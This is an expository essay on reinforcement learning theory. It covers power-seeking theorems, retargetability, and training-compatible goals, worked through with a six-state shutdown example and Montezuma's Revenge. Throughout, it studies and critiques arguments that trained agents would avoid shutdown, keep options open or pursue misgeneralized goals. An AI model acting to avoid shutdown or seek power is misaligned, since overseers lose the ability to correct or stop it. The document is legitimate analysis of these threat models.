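# Which near-optimal policies training selects, and what claims about "most reward functions" predict

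## Reward functions, policies and what training leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what it does. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, a rule scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it more often takes actions whose results score well. Developers have used the method for game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it in the later stages of training large language models. AI safety researchers ask what goals, if any, a trained agent will pursue in situations that never came up in training.

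Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether a fact about most reward functions predicts anything about the one agent that a training run produces. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly one counts.

### An environment with six states

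The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The following example has six states, and taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

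| State | Actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | shut down, or go on | Shutdown, or Junction |
| Junction | left, middle or right | A, B or C |
| Shutdown, A, B, C | stay | the same state, for ever |

A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent receives as a reward at every step it spends there. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and puts more weight on rewards that come soon. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

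A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. The example has two choices at Start and three at Junction, so there are six policies without randomness. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, and a near-optimal policy falls short of that by no more than some small margin. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward is 1 in A and 0 elsewhere. Going from Start to A then returns 8.1, every other route returns nothing, and the optimal policy is plain. For an arbitrary reward function R, shutting down is optimal exactly when

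R(Shutdown) ≥ (1 − γ)·R(Junction) + γ·max{R(A), R(B), R(C)}.

As γ approaches 1, the junction's own reward drops out, and the comparison is between one number and the largest of three. Nothing else in the mathematics distinguishes the shutdown state, but this depends on a convention about how often the agent receives the reward of a terminal state (one with no way out). In Turner and colleagues' version, as in the example, the agent receives it at every step. In Krakovna and Kramar's (2023) *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the agent receives it only once, which makes shutdown less attractive from the outset.

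### Why many policies score equally well

The simplest reason is a tie. If A and B both give a reward of 1, a policy that goes to A and a policy that goes to B earn the same return, so the reward doesn't favor either. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that ties are common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, because many different chains of reasoning end in the same correct answer and get the same reward if only the answer is rewarded. Xu also shows that a small change in reward can change which policies are optimal. Changing every reward by at most δ changes the best attainable return by at most δ/(1 − γ), but adding just 0.001 to the reward in B means that no policy that goes to A is optimal any longer.

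Training also leaves gaps. Suppose that every training episode begins at Junction, with a reward of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, so that the agent never sees Start. Compare two policies:

- Policy P: at Junction, go to A; at Start, shut down.
- Policy Q: at Junction, go to A; at Start, go on.

Both agents earn the maximum reward in every training episode, and no amount of additional data of the same kind would separate them. If they are placed at Start, one switches itself off and the other does not. Krakovna and Kramar study a stricter version, in which the agent must choose whether to shut down in an unfamiliar state and cannot reach any state it knew from training.

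Even when training includes the situations that would reveal a wrong goal, it may include too few of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. If returns run from 0 to 1 and α is the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. Because computing power is finite, real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible return, and if α ≤ ε, the corner-running policy is within that margin. With one unusual maze in a thousand and ε = 0.001, training can therefore produce a mouse that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, and the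 failure becomes apparent only when the unusual mazes become common. The theorem shows that such a near-optimal policy exists, but not whether training would find it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model what makes one near-optimal policy likelier than another.

Training also does not always reach a near-optimal policy. In the grid-world experiments of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), several routes to the goal were equally good, so there was no single optimal policy. Many runs stayed at one of a few inferior policies for long periods, then switched quite suddenly to a better one. The policy such a run produces therefore depends partly on when training is stopped.

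### How training changes a policy network

In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in a description of the state and outputs a probability for each action. The network has a policy even before training. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) examines the routes that networks with random weights take through an environment, which supply the first training data. For language models, reinforcement learning starts from a trained network. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe the common recipe, in which developers first train a network to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, and then apply reinforcement learning with a reward function learned from human judgements.

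The training loop is similar from either starting point. The agent acts for a while, and for each action the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much more return the action brought than the policy would have earned on average from that state. The algorithm then computes the gradient, the direction to nudge each weight to make the action more probable, and takes a small step in that direction, scaled by the advantage. A negative advantage reverses the step. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, also limits how far a batch of experience can push an action's probability.

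Suppose a network at Junction starts by choosing A, B and C equally often, and only A gives a reward. Episodes that end in A have a positive advantage and the rest have a negative one, so the network learns to choose A more often. Once it chooses A almost every time, reaching A is no better than expected, so the advantage shrinks towards zero and the updates fade. No update directly trains the network's behaviour at Start, but that behaviour still changes as a by-product because the same weights serve every state.

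Inductive bias is whatever makes training arrive at one solution when another would fit the data equally well. The term goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the training examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes two kinds. A restriction bias rules solutions out, as when an engineer allows only straight lines. A soft bias keeps every curve available but favors some, for instance through a penalty that grows with the curve's complexity.

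The training algorithm can introduce a bias that nobody specified. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss a clear case, a linear model with at least as many weights as data points. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, it settles on the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. For example, a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on the input (1, 1) with the answer 2 fits perfectly whenever its weights sum to 2. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so a start at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while a start at (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). The two trained models differ only because of their starting points, but on the new input (1, 0) the first answers 1 and the second answers 2.5.

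### The training reward and the agent's goal

A network trained on a reward function will not necessarily pursue that reward, or pursue anything. In the loop above, the reward scales the updates, and the network need never receive it as an input. Textbooks, however, often treat reward and goal as one thing. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states a "reward hypothesis" that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal, which works well as a way of specifying a task.

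Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward reinforces some of the computations inside a network, and that what the finished network aims at is a separate matter. Krakovna and Kramar also keep the two apart. They assume, as they acknowledge, that the agent learns a goal, and they represent that goal by its own reward function, which can differ from the one used in training. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

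Behaviour in training cannot show which goal that is. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that different rewards can share one optimal policy, and that adding a constant to every reward changes no decision. The six-state environment provides a less trivial example. Suppose one goal assigns 1 to A and 0 to everything else, and another assigns 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.8 to Shutdown. At γ = 0.9, an agent with either goal goes from Start to A, since 0.8 is less than 0.9 × 1. If the way to A is then blocked, an agent with the first goal has nothing to gain anywhere, while an agent with the second shuts down, because 0.8 exceeds 0.9 × 0.5.

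### Three places to count

Saying what most of the candidates that training leaves open would do requires a measure, a way of assigning weight to parts of a collection. This is true of finite collections as well as infinite ones. Suppose there are four reward functions, each of which gives a reward of 1 in a single end state (Shutdown, A, B or C) and 0 elsewhere. With equal weights, going on from Start is optimal under three quarters of them. Someone who believes that designers will usually build an agent to accept shutdown might put 70 per cent of the weight on the Shutdown function, which leaves only 30 per cent on functions under which going on is optimal. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, form all the versions of it that permute which states get which rewards, and explicitly weight each version equally, though they remark in a footnote that some versions may be likelier than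 others in practice.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the weights. Three quarters of the simple reward functions favour going on. If we count policies, the functions from states to actions, the share falls to a half, because three of the six in the example go on and three shut down.

A measure can also be defined on the network's parameters. Each setting of the weights determines one function, here a policy, and many settings can give the same one. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. A measure on parameters therefore induces a measure on functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues that randomly samples the weights of small networks to obtain a distribution over functions, which need not be uniform. A behaviour's volume is the share of parameter space that produces it.

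Toy controllers, used here in place of networks, show how much volume depends on design. One controller stores a number for each of the five actions at Start and Junction, and in each state takes the action with the highest number. Another stores a number for each of the four end states and heads for the reachable one with the highest number. Either controller can produce all six policies. Suppose the numbers are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and only the settings that go to A from Junction are kept, as the training episodes required. From Start, half of the first controller's remaining settings shut down, compared with a quarter of the second's, even though the training data and reward are the same for both.

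The power-seeking theorems are claims about most reward functions, while a training run ends at one particular setting of the parameters. Such claims would predict what training produces if training worked roughly like a random draw from the reward functions that fit the data, which Krakovna and Kramar adopt as a simplifying assumption.

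## The case that most reward functions favour seeking power

Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Sceptics, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspected that the worry came from projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues developed their theorems to clarify this dispute, asking how much of the tendency follows from the structure of an environment, without any assumption about instincts.

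### Options and power

To count an agent's options, we need to describe what it can do without referring to rewards. Turner and colleagues use the state visit distribution, a list of how many discounted time steps a policy spends in each state. In the six-state environment, a policy that goes from Start to A spends 1 step in Start, γ steps in Junction and γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) steps in A. The policy's return is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward, and an optimal policy is one with the largest return. The six policies have four different visit distributions from Start, because the three that shut down differ only in what they would do at Junction, which they never reach. Three of the four distributions come from policies that go on to Junction, and one comes from the policies that shut down.

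Power, on this account, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. For a distribution D over reward functions, Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the best expected return attainable from state s under the reward function R, and E averages over reward functions drawn from D. They subtract R(s) because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

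Suppose that under D, the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At Shutdown the agent can only stay, so the POWER there is 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. At Junction it can pick the best of three end states, so the POWER there is 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going on from Start therefore seeks more POWER than shutting down.

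However, the comparison depends on D. If D puts all its weight on the function that gives 1 in Shutdown and 0 elsewhere, then Shutdown has a POWER of 1 and Junction has a POWER of 0. A general claim that going on is the power-seeking action must therefore cover many distributions at once.

### The vote within an orbit

Turner and colleagues base such a claim on orbits. An orbit is the set of all permuted versions of one reward function, or of one distribution over reward functions. They call an inequality true for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds strictly for at least as many members as the reverse strict inequality does. They compare this to a vote among the orbit's members, with ties counted as abstentions.

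The proof pairs each reward function that favours shutting down with one that favours going on. It assumes an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so that only the end state matters. If a reward function makes Shutdown strictly best, swapping the rewards of Shutdown and A gives A the highest reward and makes going on strictly best. Swapping them again restores the original function, so two different functions never have the same partner. In every orbit, therefore, at least as many reward functions favour going on as favour shutting down.

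Pairing Shutdown with A alone shows only that shutting down is best in at most half of the permutations. In this environment, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so shutting down is best in 1 of 4 permutations and going on is best in 3 of 4. Including Start and Junction gives 720 permutations of six different rewards, but the share stays the same because those two states contribute nothing to the long-run average. With k alternatives to shutdown, the share is 1 in k + 1, so an agent with 99 alternatives would choose shutdown under one permutation in a hundred.

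The 2021 paper proved the "at least half" version and left open whether more symmetries guarantee a larger majority. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that they do. For example, in a small environment where shutdown is one of four states where the agent can stay forever, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit.

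The result is strong because it holds for every orbit. The majority does not come from a peculiar choice of distribution, such as independent uniform rewards. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and any four different numbers give the same 3 in 4. There is no set of reward values for which most of the possible assignments favour shutdown.

### What the theorems require

In larger environments an agent may never settle in a single state, so Turner and colleagues count long-run patterns instead. Each pattern records the share of time a policy spends in each state. Suppose one set of patterns contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping states in pairs turns every pattern in the smaller set into one in the larger. Suppose also that neither set shares states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions, ending up in the larger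 set is at least as likely to maximise average reward as ending up in the smaller one.

One consequence is that for any single state where an agent could stay for ever, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere, provided there are at least two other such states. The agent may still pass through that state. For example, a robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay on that exact spot, but it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because it is terminal, so an agent can avoid ending up there only by never entering it.

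Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player through a maze. They keep the rules, drop the usual score and allow any reward function over states. In the situation they describe, going left immediately kills the player and leads to a "game over" state, while going in any other direction lets the player still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the real score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one state-based reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

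The 2021 paper has a separate result for agents that discount the future. It covers every discount rate but requires a closer match, in which each course of action in the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger set that visits corresponding states at the same times. The six-state environment doesn't meet this condition, because Shutdown is one step from Start while A, B and C are two steps away.

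The failure can reverse the majority. If γ = 0.5 and the six states have the rewards −1, −10, −100, −1,000, −10,000 and −100,000 in some order, shutting down is optimal in 396 of the 720 possible orders. An agent that goes on must pass through Junction, and a heavy penalty there can outweigh anything it reaches afterwards. As γ approaches 1, that penalty matters less and less, and the number falls to 180. Adding a waiting room between Start and Shutdown would also make the pairing argument work, and at every discount rate, because one could then swap the waiting room with Junction and Shutdown with A.

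Loops cause another difficulty. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, wrote an early informal summary in which most reward functions favour one action over another if the part of the environment it leads to contains a copy of the part the other leads to. After a reader objected, he found a counterexample with four states. The agent can move both ways between Z and S, one way from S to A and one way from A to B, and it can stay in any state. From S, moving to Z keeps all four states reachable, while moving to A leaves only A and B, so the summary implied that most reward functions favour Z. But a patient agent in S has no reason to go through Z to reach A or B. If the four rewards differ, it should go straight to A in the half of all permutations where A or B has the highest reward, and to Z in only the quarter where Z does.

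The formal theorem still holds because a policy in this setting assigns one fixed action to each state. A policy that moves from S to Z does so every time it returns to S, so it never reaches A. Shah corrected the summary by requiring the two actions to lead to separate sets of future options.

A related example in the appendix of the 2021 paper shows that an action can lead to a state with higher POWER without being more likely to be optimal. With independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. POWER averages how well an agent can do from a state, whereas the probability of optimality measures how often going there is the best move, and a state with many options may still be a detour. Turner and colleagues conclude that the two measures agree at a fork, where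 two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

The theorems also assume finitely many states, full observability and an agent that follows an optimal policy. The proofs need exact copies, which irregular random events can make inexact. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalize and left partial observation, imperfect policies and near-copies to later work.

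### Near-optimal policies

Real training most plainly violates the assumption of optimality. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes this assumption slightly. If one action seeks strictly more POWER than another and is also strictly more likely to be optimal, both comparisons still hold for policies within ε of optimal, provided ε is small enough, though the theorem does not specify how small. At the other extreme, if all rewards lie between b and c, every policy counts as near-optimal once ε, measured in reward per step, reaches c − b.

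The six-state environment illustrates the sizes involved. In this example, rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and policies are evaluated by their average reward. An action counts as near-optimal if some policy within ε of the best takes it.

| Margin ε | Going on is near-optimal | Shutting down is near-optimal | Both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 35% | 19% |
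| 0.25 | 92% | 50% | 42% |

At a margin of 0.1, shutting down and avoiding shutdown are both near-optimal for about a fifth of reward functions. An agent that always chose shutdown in these cases would shut down for 35 per cent of all reward functions, and for about half of them at a margin of 0.25. Turner notes in a remark after the theorem that an agent following some near-optimal policy may seek power less often because of, for example, a tie-breaking rule. The inductive bias of a training process can act as such a rule.

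### Retargetability in place of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality assumption altogether. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, which could be a reward function or just a number, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a set A or a set B. A parameter setting favours whichever set it makes likelier. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose n permutations do this, the procedure accepts the new settings, and different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points. Then each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a partner. In every orbit, the settings that favour B therefore outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

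Their introductory example reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: eating an apple, eating a cherry or dying. An agent assigns them the utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability of death under three ways of choosing an outcome. A maximizer takes the outcome with the highest utility, a minimizer takes the one with the lowest, and a satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

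| Utilities of apple, cherry, death | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The maximizer and the minimizer each survive under four of the six permutations. The satisficer favours survival under two and death under none. An agent that picks outcomes at random, with odds that grow exponentially with utility, behaves much like the maximizer here and dies with probability 0.993 when death has the highest utility. More generally, the majority appears for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the larger set contains n suitable copies of the smaller one.

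The definition also covers an agent that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random, since it never favours death over the two fruits together. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always chooses death, because that agent is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a simple agent that, unlike the maximizer and the satisficer, has to learn. It has five actions, each with a fixed reward, and 100 trials to find the best one. On most trials it repeats the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε (here an exploration rate) it tries another. They show that it finds the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is over 99 per cent for ε = 0.2. If we permute the rewards among the actions, the learner's choice therefore follows the highest reward almost as reliably as a perfect maximizer's would. Across each orbit, the learner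 favours the other four actions over any given one by at least 4 to 1.

### From Pac-Man to learned policies

Turner and Tadepalli consider a harder case, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room. The answer depends on what one permutes, and they work through several possibilities.

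In the simplest version of the argument, a reward function assigns an arbitrary number to every screen the agent might see at step 1,000, and the agent brings about the screen with the highest number. The agent can reach far more screens by leaving the room than by staying, because outside it can find other rooms, items and scores. If leaving makes n times as many screens reachable, then at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. But nobody trains agents on typical reward functions of this kind, which would look like random noise to a person.

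In a more realistic version, the reward depends on what the agent is carrying at the end, and each of the four kinds of item has its own value. Inside the first room, the agent can finish with a key or with nothing. Outside, it can also finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each other item in turn shows that reward functions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least 3 to 1, again assuming the agent finds the best available result.

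The majority can even reverse depending on what we permute. Suppose the player dies unless its first action is to climb down the ladder. If the rewards are assigned to the five possible first actions, permuting them produces a 4-to-1 majority for the other four actions, all of which are fatal. If the rewards are assigned to later outcomes, the majority favours climbing down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargeting over actions as less worrying but also less useful, since people generally want to direct an AI system towards results.

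For networks that have to learn the game, Turner and Tadepalli rely on published results and informal argument. The deep Q-network (DQN), an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero, so it never collected even the first key. Changing the value of a key or a sword would not affect its training, because it would never receive either reward, and so it cannot be retargeted to leave the room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers promising places and returns to them, can explore far more of the game, and they expect it to be highly retargetable. They speculate that better algorithms in general will be more retargetable, since a training method is useful partly because developers can use it to train for many different tasks.

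They extend this to advanced AI. They suggest that a sufficiently capable training process would instil different internal goals when given different rewards, and would produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. They call the step about internal goals speculation.

This version of the argument permutes the reward function that developers feed into training, while the algorithm and the way it initializes the network stay fixed, so it does not assume that training draws a goal at random. It requires only that permuting the rewards redirects the trained behaviour in the required way, whether or not the network values the reward itself. This has to be shown for each training method, and the detailed proof for a learning algorithm concerns the five-action learner. The condition can fail when the reward is zero everywhere, because every permutation leaves it unchanged.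 In Montezuma's Revenge, the inductive bias would then tend to keep the agent in the first room.

### Which rewards designers choose

A 3-to-1 majority across an orbit becomes a probability of 3/4 only if each member of the orbit is equally likely to be used. Turner and colleagues concede this in their footnote about the equal weights, known as the counting measure.

Extending the theorem to distributions does not remove the problem. If the designer who puts 70 per cent of the weight on the Shutdown function gives the other three end states 10 per cent each, permuting the end states produces four versions of this distribution. In three of the four, going on is optimal with a probability of 90 per cent. The fourth is the designer's own distribution, in which shutting down is optimal with a probability of 70 per cent. The theorem holds for this orbit, but it gives the designer no reason to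 change those beliefs.

Turner and colleagues argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power wherever the conditions of the theorems hold. There is prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify a member of the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a plausible warning about design, but counting reward functions does not establish it. The count would bear directly on designers' mistakes if those mistakes resembled random exchanges of reward between states. Forgetting to penalize broken vases is a different kind of error, because it leaves the rewards of most states related to one another much as before.

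Seeking power in this sense need not be harmful. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a mapmaking robot that keeps itself running, as people would want it to. The 2021 paper leaves open when a policy that seeks POWER would take power away from others. Turner and his coauthors still thought that its results were relevant to real systems, and they warned that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But they also wrote that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and Turner has since rejected using the theorems to predict what trained networks will do.

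## The case for counting only goals that fit the training data

If an agent pursues a goal, its behaviour in training is evidence of what that goal is. Krakovna and Kramar therefore considered only goals consistent with that behaviour, and proved that most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown in one kind of new situation. Their short paper is the main attempt to extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents.

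### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar divide an environment's states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A reward function is training-compatible if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action has the highest expected return under that function. The training-compatible goal set contains all such functions. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

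In the six-state environment, counting only goals that fit the training data can leave the share that favours shutdown unchanged. Suppose training episodes begin at Junction, and the agent tries A, B and C and learns to go to A. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, only the eight that make A better than B and C fit this training data. Two thirds of the goals are therefore ruled out, but Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the remaining eight, the same one-quarter share as among all 24.

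However, some reward swaps are no longer available. For example, swapping the rewards of Shutdown and B can produce a goal that ranks B above A, which conflicts with the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar avoid this problem by assuming that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

### The reward swap

In their setting, the agent arrives in an unfamiliar state where one action is certain to shut it down. The other actions lead to further unvisited states. Some of these are recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. The simplest example is a state where the agent can stay.

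Let T be the shutdown state and S a recurrent state, with rewards r(T) and r(S). Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to S under a policy that keeps returning there. A visit one step after the new state counts as 1, a visit two steps after it counts as γ, and so on. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so V is greater than 1 when γ is high enough. The proof then has three steps.

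1. Suppose shutting down is optimal. Then r(T) must be at least V × r(S), or the agent would do better by returning to S. Since V is greater than 1, r(T) is greater than r(S).
2. Swap the two rewards. Returning to S now earns at least V × r(T), while shutting down earns only r(S), so shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so its training behaviour is still optimal under the new function, which therefore also belongs to the compatible set.

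For example, suppose S is one step away, the agent can stay there, and γ = 0.9, so that V = 10. With a reward of 20 in T and 1 in S, shutting down earns 20 and staying in S earns 10. After the rewards are swapped, shutting down earns 1 and staying in S earns 200. If S is farther away, γ must be higher for V to exceed 1. When the agent takes ten steps to reach S, γ must be above about 0.82.

If n recurrent states satisfy this condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n different partners that favour avoiding it. By Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals then favour avoiding shutdown. With n = 9, a goal drawn uniformly from the compatible goals has at most a 10 per cent chance of favouring shutdown.

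The proof has two small gaps. If a goal assigns zero to every state the agent can reach from the new state, all actions there are equally good and the swap changes nothing, so such goals must be left out of the count. The third step also requires that the agent could not have reached S or T from a training state. If an untried door in a training room led to S, a large enough reward in S would make opening that door optimal and the agent's training behaviour suboptimal. Separate levels of a game would meet this requirement.

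### What the assumptions contribute

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and invite others to relax them or investigate how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects that goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are nonnegative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

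The assumption that rewards are nonnegative matters because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. Suppose nine states are one step away, the agent can stay in any of them, and γ = 0.9. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal only when its reward is at least ten times the highest of the other nine, which has a probability of one in ten billion. If the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, staying in a state adds a negative reward at every step, and shutting down is optimal with a probability of 65 per cent. Adding a constant to every reward changes no decision when rewards continue for ever, but here it can change whether shutting down is optimal for most reward functions.

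Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, mention an extreme case from earlier work, in which an agent receives negative rewards everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Such cases bear out a general warning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that results give only limited support to the instrumental convergence thesis if they depend on substantial assumptions about final goals or the environment.

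The result, though, comes mostly from combining the uniform draw with the separation between training states and new ones. Because of the separation, everything relevant to the agent's choice lies outside its training, and because the draw is uniform, every rearrangement of the rewards there is equally likely. The bound is therefore the same whatever the training contained. Suppose developers train a robot in a thousand rooms and reward it for switching itself off in every one. If they then put it in a new room with nine suitable recurrent states, at least nine tenths of the compatible goals still favour staying on, because the states of that room are new.

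Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this assumption, which he calls "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward". He compares the agent to a person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. The person could steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that the person will walk away, because experience with theft and other animals carries over. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

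*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related objection to the original theorems. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street and abhors robbing her could not easily have had those two values swapped. Permuting values is mathematically simple, but that doesn't make training at all likely to produce the result.

This is a strong objection to the uniform draw, but it does not settle what an agent would do about shutdown. An agent that learned to finish its tasks could carry that over to a new situation as readily as one that learned to accept shutdown. Thorstad allows that current training may include too little experience with shutdown requests. He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that situations like theirs are common, or that they would involve catastrophic behaviour.

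The proof still works with a non-uniform draw, provided that a goal favouring shutdown is no likelier than each of its n swapped partners. If training makes such a goal up to k times as likely as each partner, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + k). With n = 9, the guarantee is a half when k = 9 and a tenth when k = 81. A bias towards accepting shutdown therefore removes most of the guarantee only if k is large relative to n. With a million suitable recurrent states, k would have to be about a million to bring the guarantee down to a half. Whether training can produce such large differences depends on its inductive bias, and the theorem's only assumption about that bias is the uniform draw.

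"Uniform" also needs a definition when the set is infinite, since no probability distribution gives equal weight to all nonnegative numbers. Thorstad suggests capping the rewards and rounding them to a finite set of values. The proof would also work if the unvisited rewards were drawn independently from one distribution.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, writes that the result moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility "rather than discharging it". This slightly understates the idealization, because the result still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal once it reaches the new state.

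### Probable and predictive

Krakovna and Kramar took the words "probable" and "predictive" in their title from a test Rohin Shah proposed for arguments about what AI systems want. A notion of "objective" is probable if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have objectives of that kind. It is predictive if knowing that a system has such an objective, and how the system behaved on limited training data, lets us predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations, such as whether it will turn against its developers once it could succeed.

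Shah could not find a notion that passed both tests. If an objective is any function that an agent's behaviour maximizes in all situations, then every agent has one, but the function may only record what the agent does. If the function must be simple, such as the number of paperclips in the world, it would predict a great deal, but Shah saw no strong argument that trained networks must have such objectives. Training-compatible goals fail the prediction test because many different goals fit the same training behaviour but imply different behaviour elsewhere.

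Krakovna and Kramar propose predicting only what most of the compatible goals have in common. This is a sensible response to Shah's problem, since we can be confident that an agent will avoid shutdown without knowing which goal it has. But that confidence depends on the further claim that training draws uniformly from the compatible goals, and this claim must itself be probable.

When Krakovna presented the result online, Turner objected that its assumptions give low probability to what experiments had already found. His example was a network trained to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within a five-by-five region in the top-right corner. Reward functions compatible with that training can reward anything in other mazes, such as only standing in the bottom-left square. A goal drawn uniformly from this set would rarely lead the mouse towards the top right or towards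 cheese in a new maze, yet the trained network showed both tendencies. Turner had predicted this before seeing the results, reasoning informally that a network develops motivations related to whatever regularly accompanied reward in training.

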